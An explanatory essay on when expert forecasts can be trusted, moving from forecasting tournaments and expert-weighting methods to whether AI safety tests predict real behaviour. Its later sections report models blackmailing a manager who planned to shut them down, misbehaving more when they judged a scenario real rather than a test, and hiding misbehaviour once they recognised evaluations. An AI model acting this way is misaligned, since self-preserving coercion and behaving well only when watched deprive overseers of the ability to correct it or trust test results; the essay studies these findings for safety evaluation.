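The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite opinions of experts. In the Israeli army, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Klein had studied fire commanders, who could make good decisions within moments and notice signs that a house was about to collapse.

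In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Her surroundings must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and she must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, their prices would already have risen.

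Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease to the patients he examined, and their illness appeared to confirm his hunches.

An untestable question fails the feedback condition by definition, since nobody can practise on such questions and learn from the results. This is a reason to distrust hunches about them, but not answers reached by calculation, such as astronomers' prediction of an eclipse in 2130. An intuition trained on testable questions might also work on a similar untestable one, but Kahneman and Klein think that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters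 are better at predicting rain than hail. An expert's confidence is little help in deciding which hunches to trust, because a hunch based on skill feels the same as one that isn't.

Kahneman and Klein thought it was impossible to forecast politics over the long term. They pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that might have been female, and that nobody can say what the twentieth century would then have been like. They relied on a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts had forecast no better than well-informed newspaper readers. But most of the forecasts Tetlock had been able to score by then were for no more than five years ahead.

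### A tournament about catastrophes

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. There were 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the organisers could check whether accuracy on the short-term questions was linked to opinions on the long-term ones.

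Events had settled 38 of the questions by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. A comparison group of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant.

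Superforecasters and specialists made different mistakes. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across that result and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. But specialists were less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when specialists had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

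Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

People who had done well on the 38 settled questions gave much the same answers to the long-run questions as people who had done badly. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

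These correlations don't show that the optimists and the pessimists are equally likely to be right. They compare forecasters' accuracy with their opinions, because nobody can yet score the opinions themselves. As a simplified example, suppose half of the accurate forecasters expect a catastrophe by 2100 and half don't, and the inaccurate ones divide in the same way. Learning who is accurate then doesn't change the odds between the two views. One view is still right, and there may be excellent evidence for it from other sources.

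The result is mild evidence against short-run skill carrying over to long-run questions. If 70% of accurate forecasters would get the question about 2100 right, and only 50% of inaccurate ones, the accurate group would lean noticeably towards one answer. It didn't, so skill at predicting the next three years probably helps little with the rest of the century. This conclusion is only probable because 38 questions, several of them about the same fast-moving technology, are a noisy measure of skill, and a modest effect could have gone undetected.

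Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the settled questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A person who rarely expects anything dramatic would have scored well on those questions and also given low estimates of catastrophe by 2100. That tendency would explain both her good record and her optimism, so the record wouldn't be much evidence for the optimism.

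Tetlock was also among the organisers who published the tournament's first results, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. People strongly convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when there was less risk of an embarrassing result.

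If that is right, expert opinion is less trustworthy on untestable questions, where experts run no risk of embarrassment. But there is a more innocent explanation, which is that anyone who sincerely believes AI will become very dangerous, though not for a decade or two, should make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The convinced participants also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, but this shows only that they misjudged the other participants, not that they misjudged AI.

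### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The tournament's questions about 2100 will stay open for a long time, and an analyst at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, learned little from older forecasts. The organisation's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes his search through past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so nobody could tell whether the correct ones had been difficult to make.

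Tetlock had some better data from his own earlier surveys. In 1988 he had asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, along with questions about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022. By then India, Pakistan and North Korea had become declared nuclear powers, and nine of the 40 territorial changes had happened.

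Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers with the Brier score. If *f* is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, her score is

(*f* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The rule is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

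The table gives the average scores. Its last column shows what someone would have scored by giving every candidate a probability equal to the share of candidates that changed.

| Subject and years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same probability for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
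| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

All the scores look good compared with 0.25, mostly because few candidates changed, so a forecast near zero was usually safe. The last column is a stricter standard, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the share that would change. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists scored half the figure in that column, and the other forecasters scored four-fifths of it. The specialists had no advantage on borders, where neither group was far ahead of the simple rule after 25 years.

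For the 25-year period, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters, so they weren't just quicker to raise the alarm. Their advantage was also larger for longer-range forecasts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, uses a measure that amounts to the chance that a country that went nuclear had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. For specialists, it fell from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25 years, and for the others it fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

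So Kahneman and Klein were too pessimistic about at least one long-range political question. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, thinks the spread of nuclear weapons has more regular causes than border changes do. To build a bomb, a government needs certain technology and a strong enough motive, and a specialist can check for both. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, and hardly anybody is an expert on separatism in both Canada and Sri Lanka. Treisman's explanation fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition fairly well, even though the specialists can't have had much practice at 25-year forecasts.

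Tetlock and colleagues openly acknowledge the study's faults. It had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and it classed people as specialists based on how they described their own work. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could choose only multiples of 10%, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to put zero. The researchers also chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

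There were also few events. The main comparison between specialists and others treats 126 combinations of candidate, survey year and time span as separate observations. Only ten involve a country that went nuclear, and five of them involve Pakistan, so a different decision by Pakistan could have changed the result a good deal. The researchers tested some alternative histories and found that if Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' advantage would have been slightly larger, because they had given Iran a higher probability than the others had.

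The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the nuclear specialists said 5% on average and the others 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if somebody had, and no one can rerun history to find out which estimate was more reasonable. For the century to 2097, the specialists said 40% and the others 42%. These estimates are so close that the specialists' record can't help anybody choose between them, even if it shows real skill.

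Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them to 100 years. By this projection, the nuclear specialists would still do better than someone who always says 50%. That is an easy standard to meet, because someone who always says "no" also meets it until a quarter of the events have happened. The projection also extrapolates from three tested points to an untested one.

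### Weighting experts by their answers

People who need an answer now can't wait 25 years to learn which experts to trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, which he called the classical model, for finding out in an afternoon. Analysts have used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and many other subjects. They ask each expert the questions they want answered, along with a set of calibration questions from the same field, usually ten or more. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts do or soon will.

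Experts answer with ranges. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a low figure, a middle one and a high one, chosen so that she thinks there is a 90% chance that the truth lies between the low and the high. The analysts then score her calibration answers in two ways:

- Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss by at least as much through bad luck. If seven out of ten true values fall outside her 90% ranges, that probability is about one in 110,000.
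- Informativeness measures how narrow her ranges are. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless.

The analysts weight each expert in proportion to the product of the two scores, and give no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. If one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1.2 for informativeness, and a second scores 0.1 and 2.0, their products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the first gets 75% of the weight and the second 25%. A third expert with an accuracy of 0.001 would probably get no weight, even if she were highly distinguished.

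Most experts score below the conventional minimum for statistical accuracy, which is 5%. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 reached that minimum. In most of the studies, though, at least one or two experts did.

Chance alone doesn't explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the real experts had differed only by chance, their average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. An expert who does well on some calibration questions therefore tends to do well on others in the same set.

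### Does the weighting work on new questions?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the weighted combination of experts beat a simple average in 32 of 33 studies. But that test uses the same calibration questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours weighting. Robert Clemen, a specialist in decision analysis, had raised this problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), where he also asked whether the method encourages experts to report honestly. To test the method on questions that played no part in setting the weights, he removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the prediction for the missing question. Weighting beat the simple average in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

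Cooke replied that removing single questions is unfair to weighting, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one tail. The first expert looks four times as credible as the second, so the combined chance of tails is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

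A fair complaint is that the method has to predict the missing tail without the evidence that was just removed, but this also shows how sensitive the weights can be to a single answer.

Later tests set aside about a fifth of the calibration questions for testing, use the rest to set the experts' weights, and repeat this for every possible split. In these tests, weighting beat the simple average in 26 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies and in 42 of the 49 in the larger collection. These results are far too lopsided to be chance, so Clemen's main doubt, about whether weighting helps on new questions, now looks mistaken, at least for questions of the same kind.

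The weighted combinations won because their ranges were much narrower. Their average statistical accuracy on the questions set aside was lower than that of the simple averages, 0.43 against 0.54. A company choosing between investments might accept lower accuracy in return for narrower ranges, but someone deciding how high to build a flood wall might prefer a wide range that contains the true value.

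The weights given to experts can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, analysts repeatedly set aside three questions and weighted the experts on the rest. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions the analysts had set aside. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

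The questions set aside are still calibration questions, so these tests can't show that skill carries over to the study's main questions, whose answers analysts rarely learn. In one of the 49 studies, 21 experts judged the risk that earth movements pose to possible nuclear waste sites in Japan, and answered 16 calibration questions. Analysts can check answers about past earthquakes, or eventually about next year's, but not about an earthquake 50,000 years from now. Weighting experts by their performance is probably still better than treating them all alike, because someone whose 90% ranges usually miss the true answer on familiar questions is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar ones.

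### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, observe that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward good answers without knowing the correct ones. All of these methods score people against one another.

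Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known method in 2004 and called it a Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose experts expect 20% of their colleagues to say that a repository will leak, and 30% say so. Each expert who said it will leak earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 points. Each expert who said it won't leak loses about 0.13 points, because that answer was less common than predicted. Experts also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

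Respondents do well to answer honestly because a person's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. Someone who believes the repository will leak should expect that belief to be a little more common than other people think, so her real opinion is the one she should expect to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that if many respondents share the same background assumptions and the others answer honestly, she can't expect to do better by answering dishonestly.

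The repository itself doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation. If it never leaks, the experts who said it would still keep their points.

Prelec and his colleagues later showed that when a minority knows something the majority doesn't, "surprisingly common" answers, those given more often than people predict, are often correct. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also know that others get this wrong, so "not Philadelphia" is more common than people predict. This method can find knowledge that some people in a group already have, but on an untestable question perhaps no one has it, and the surprisingly common answer may be wrong.

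Reciprocal scoring, the method behind the forecasts of COVID-19 deaths under different American policies, is simpler. Forecasters in one group try to predict the median forecast of another skilled group, and score better the closer they get. If each group expects the other to work hard on the real question, the easiest way to predict the other group's answer is to work hard on that question too. On questions that events later settled, its inventors found that reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as rewarding accuracy directly did, which is a good reason to think it makes people try.

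Reciprocal scoring penalises anyone who uses knowledge that the other group lacks. It would also have penalised the people in the 2022 tournament who overestimated everyone else's fear of AI, even if AI proves as dangerous as they believe.

Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed self-resolving prediction markets in 2023. In an ordinary prediction market, traders earn money when the event they bet on happens. In a self-resolving market, people state probabilities one after another, each having seen the earlier forecasts, until the market closes at a random moment. The operator then pays most of them according to how well their forecasts anticipated a late one. The late forecast serves as a substitute for the truth because the person making it has seen all the earlier ones. This is sensible if the earlier forecasters each contributed some real information, but if they all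 relied on the same faulty source, the late forecaster will have relied on it too.

With all three methods, experts who share a mistake can still score well. The astronomers who treated two kinds of pulsating star as one could have accurately predicted one another's estimates of the distances to other galaxies, so reciprocal scoring or a self-resolving market would have scored them very highly.

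## Does an AI system's behaviour in tests predict what it does where no test is possible?

Companies test a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by sending it thousands of prompts and judging its replies. These tests show how often the model lies or helps with dangerous requests in those conversations. They can't show what it would do with a real chance to cause great harm, because testers can't safely give it one. For example, testers wouldn't connect a model to a working power grid to find out whether it would black out a city.

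Testers can stage such a chance, but they may not learn much from it. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky compares the problem to King Lear's. Before dividing his kingdom, Lear asks his three daughters how much they love him. Two flatter him, then turn on him once they have the land. They had good reason to please him while he was king, so he couldn't learn how they would treat him without his power until he gave it up.

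Other cases can't be tested because they don't exist yet. Nobody can test the model that a company will train next spring, or foresee every program that customers will connect to this year's model. *Trans Humeanism* contrasts safety research with classical science. The planets kept moving in the same way while astronomers worked out the laws, but AI companies constantly change the systems that safety researchers study. Engineers usually design an aircraft system to a specification and then check that the system meets it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI developers, by contrast, discover what a model can do only after training it. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes.

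A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. Companies can watch how it behaves after release, but by then people are relying on it.

### How much a clean result shows

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies evaluations in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. To support conclusions about real use, such an evaluation must establish that it has enough trials to detect the harm, that its prompts represent those the model will receive, and that the model also behaves well on prompts outside the test and hasn't just learned to pass it.

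How many trials a test needs depends on how rare the harm is. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight tests that Kaur examined has 2,100. The table gives the chance that a model produces no harmful reply during a test.

| True rate of harmful replies | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
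| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

A clean result on AdvBench is good evidence that the rate of harmful replies is below one in 100, but hardly any evidence about rates of one in 10,000. By the rule of three, it can show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%. Seven of the eight tests are large enough to detect a rate of one in 100 at least 95% of the time, but none has the 2,995 prompts needed to do the same for one in 1,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a model that gave a harmful reply once in 100,000 conversations would give 1,000 harmful replies a day.

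Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. The eight tests had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting this. These figures assume harm rates that nobody has measured well. One of the tests measures whether a model refuses harmless requests and another consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so neither measures harmful replies.

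The number of prompts also exaggerates how many separate trials a test contains, because its authors often write many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. If each template produced 25 prompts, and the results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials on AdvBench would be roughly

520 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 153

Companies rarely publish enough information to make such corrections possible. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials, and none that reported how closely related the trials were.

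Skilled testers can learn much more than a fixed list of prompts can show, and from far fewer attempts. Suppose a team that spends a week on a model can provoke harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails with a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails with 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, without provoking harm, to shift the odds between a harm rate of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 by as much. But if the team also succeeded with 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. A company therefore needs to know how the team performs against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one. Companies often build unsafe models for comparison, but they almost never publish the results.

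### Estimating the worst of a billion prompts

A fixed test can also provide information about harmful replies that never appeared in it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate how likely a particular harmful reply was, even if the model didn't give it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. This probability is negligible for most prompts, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts where it is highest.

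The researchers measure how the highest probability of a harmful reply grows as they add prompts, then extend the trend. In a simplified example, the worst of 100 prompts might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 a one-in-100,000 chance. If that trend continued, the worst of 100,000 would have a one-in-1,000 chance. When the researchers forecast the risk for about a hundred times as many prompts as they had used, most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured figure. These forecasts are rough, but the researchers could have inferred almost nothing about the risk across the larger set from a small test that found no harmful replies.

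The researchers think that forecasting for billions of prompts would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But a logarithmic graph makes large steps look small, and Butler and Finelli's straight line for software bugs looked just as easy to extend. The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones. The researchers hope that past use represents future use for many risks, and they suggest updating the forecasts after release. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose users ask much the same things every month, but it doesn't help with a situation unlike any in the sample.

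### Why a few tests are enough for a car

Kaur checked whether test prompts represent real ones by comparing AdvBench and a similar test with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The messages came from ordinary users, so test prompts may still resemble those of people who set out to cause harm. But without some reason to connect the test with real use, finding no harm in the test doesn't limit how often harm could occur outside it, because a model could behave well on every test prompt and badly on others.

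The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* cites a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as an example of how hard it is to anticipate the conditions of use during testing. The software company Epic found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two-thirds of the cases.

The gap is probably wider for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, run programs or send messages. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In one of their examples, a short prompt tells the model that a company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent working at that company might see dozens of messages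 about lunch, a fire-safety policy and one email about an upgrade, and nobody would tell it that there was a decision to make or list the options.

An agent also acts over many steps, keeps notes and reacts to what happens, while a questionnaire usually ends after one reply. Studies that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite suggest that this changes behaviour. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when working as agents. The surrounding software can also change what a model can do. In one experiment with a number puzzle, organising the model's reasoning differently raised its success rate from about 7% to 74%.

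Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that people can judge a car safe after a few tests because it behaves similarly enough in most situations for those tests to represent the rest, but that nobody can assume this about a language-model agent. A few serious lapses are also enough to make an agent unsafe, even if it performs well on average. For example, it might handle 9,999 tasks well and delete a company's records during the next.

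Norton's comparison of bismuth and wax helps to explain the difference. A mechanic who tests a car's brakes knows that stopping distance depends on speed, tyres, brake pads and the road, so she knows which tests to run and where their results stop applying. Nobody has a comparable list of what an agent's behaviour depends on. Models can change their answers even when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

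Complexity alone can't make behaviour unpredictable, since people are complicated too and employers hire them after an interview and a couple of references. But an employer has spent her life among people and has a fairly good idea of which ones behave differently when the boss is away. She has much less experience with AI agents, and the next one may differ from those she knows.

### Safe, or only "saferous"?

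However varied the training and testing are, some condition, such as the date being before a certain day, will hold throughout both and later stop holding. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses such a condition to make an AI version of Goodman's "grue". A reply is "saferous" if it is safe and given while the condition holds, or dangerous and given afterwards. Every safe reply in training is also saferous, so the training examples fit "give safe replies" and "give saferous replies" equally well.

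They show with a small puzzle why data can't settle which lesson a learner will take. Suppose a rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But this rule fits the three examples too:

*x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), keeping only the remainder after dividing by 19

It turns 0 into 9. If all the rules that fit the examples count equally, each possible answer for 0 comes from exactly one in 19 of them, so the examples have taught the learner nothing about 0. The learner also can't find out from earlier puzzles which sort of rule to prefer, because predicting the next puzzle from earlier ones is a puzzle of the same kind, so it must prefer some rules before it sees any data.

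Ebtekar and colleagues favour rules that a short computer program can express, given the information already available. A long run of zeros is poor evidence that the next digit will be a one, because a program that switched to ones at that point would have to specify when to switch, which makes it longer. This counts against the hypothesis that a model will turn dangerous at an arbitrary time. It seems to count much less against the hypothesis that a model will turn dangerous when nobody is testing it, at least if the model can already recognise tests, because the extra rule is then short.

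Something rather like saferous behaviour has already occurred, with "while chatting" as the condition. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that its Claude 4 models behaved much worse as agents in some fictional ethical dilemmas than their behaviour in conversation suggested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so that good behaviour didn't fully extend to other settings. This explanation doesn't require the models to have been waiting for a chance to misbehave.

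If test results can't rule out a dangerous model, an argument about how training works might. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers an AI that only makes predictions and whose training never rewards it for what those predictions cause after release. The paper argues that dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the training, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This is the right kind of argument because it gives a reason to expect safety that doesn't depend on test results. But it applies only under these conditions, and many of today's agents don't meet them because companies train them by rewarding them for getting things done.

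### When a model recognises the test

The possibility that a model behaves differently while being tested is a practical concern as well as a logical one, because models can have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that someone is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that newer models are better at recognising tests, and that this affects how they behave.

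Anthropic's fictional dilemmas give some idea of how much a model's behaviour may depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In one, a model working as an email agent learned that a manager planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Models from all the leading developers sometimes blackmailed him, at rates of up to 96%. In one version, the experimenters told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the manager in 55% of the trials where it concluded that it was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This doesn't prove that its conclusion caused the difference, since whatever led it to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

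Researchers got more direct evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later that year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to its developers' intentions) had unexpectedly fallen to 0% on the company's existing tests. A model could score 0% by always behaving well, or just by behaving well whenever it recognised a test. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore looked for patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to recognising tests. When they weakened these patterns, some of the misbehaviour returned, so the improvement was at least partly a response to being tested.

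A made-up example shows how this distorts a score. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 2% of situations that it takes to be real. Testers will measure a rate of

0.1 × 2% = 0.2%

which is a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more tests will make them surer of the wrong number. If the next model recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise identical, its measured rate will fall to 0.02%, and it will look ten times safer. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, nobody need have intended this.

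Recognising an artificial situation can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in science fiction often do. A model might never blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. Testers who see blackmail in a contrived scenario therefore need to justify extrapolating from it to ordinary use, just as testers who see none do.

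### How far does good training carry?

Developers can improve a score by training a model on cases that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues first tried this with about 10,000 examples in which a model could have acted unethically to reach its goal but didn't. Across three tests, for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples cut it to about 1%.

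Training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that used other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training before its release. Its blackmail rate in the test was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Practice on similar cases is therefore another possible explanation for its score, besides good character and recognising the test. *AI Safety at the Frontier* warns that the obvious fix, training on cases like the test, makes the test less informative in a way that is easy to miss.

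Training on material quite unlike the tests generalised better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model was never in the dilemma itself and had no tools to act with. Training on these conversations lowered the rate on the three tests as much as the best training on similar cases had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of Claude's values.

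In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about those values and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. They conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can work better than only showing it good actions, and that doing both works best.

Training on advice changed what agents did, which is encouraging because the two situations have little in common on the surface. This suggests that the training affected something the model uses in both. But the audits are still tests, and they can't include a real opportunity to do great harm. Training also doesn't reliably generalize even to other tests. Training on cases like the test did not, and Kutasov and colleagues had to try many sets of examples to find ones that generalized well.

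Unlike a high score on one test, these experiments provide a record of extrapolations. Researchers train models in one setting and examine them in a very different one to learn how often good behaviour survives the change. This record, which seems mixed so far, can raise or lower the cap on what more tests can show.

### The Ponzi scheme

In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a dialogue about a fictional investment fund, run by Bernie Bankman, to address whether a long run of good behaviour deserves weight by itself. Every investor who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in. The fund's spokesperson says this empirical evidence shows that the next investors will receive 144% too, and that anyone who doubts it is relying on elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives.

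A character called the Epistemologist replies that the spokesperson has a theory too. Investors have seen the past payments, but nobody has seen the link between those and future ones. Bankman may be investing well, or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money, as in a Ponzi scheme. Both explanations predict the payments so far, so the payments don't favour either. An investor has to ask which kind of fund is more common, and a fund that honestly earns 20% every year is extremely rare.

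Yudkowsky then applies this to AI. Models have been pleasant and have not destroyed anybody yet, but he argues that this doesn't show that much more capable ones will be pleasant too. Early models may behave well because they can't form dangerous plans, and a later one might behave well because it can work out what people want to see. Good behaviour in either case wouldn't show what a model would do once it could get away with anything.

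The dialogue accepts simple extrapolation in some cases. The Epistemologist agrees that physicists who have measured the same electron mass for a century should expect the same value next year. Electrons have no known parts that could be changing unobserved, and no other evidence bears on the question. For AI models there is plenty of other evidence, and ignoring it doesn't make a prediction more scientific.

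A reviewer, whose review was published with the dialogue, objected that hardly anybody argues like the spokesperson. Another reader offered *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, by Barnett and colleagues (November 2025), as an example of someone arguing that way. The reviewer answered that Barnett and colleagues do engage with theory. They consider the claim that AI models have alien drives that merely happen to produce helpful behaviour in most situations. They argue that if this were true, models should misbehave in alien ways when something goes wrong. Most of the misbehaviour that people have seen looks human, and they count this as evidence against alien drives. The reviewer wasn't convinced, because an alien that wanted to persuade or threaten people would also use human language, and because some of what models do is quite strange.

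It is better to ask which kinds of model a clean test record counts against than to count good days or ignore them. As with Volkswagen's cars, which were rigged to pass emissions tests, a clean record is evidence only against models that would sometimes have revealed the problem during testing. It is strong evidence against careless dangerous models but hardly any against careful ones. Nor is good behaviour evidence *for* a careful dangerous model, so anyone who believes in one needs other grounds.

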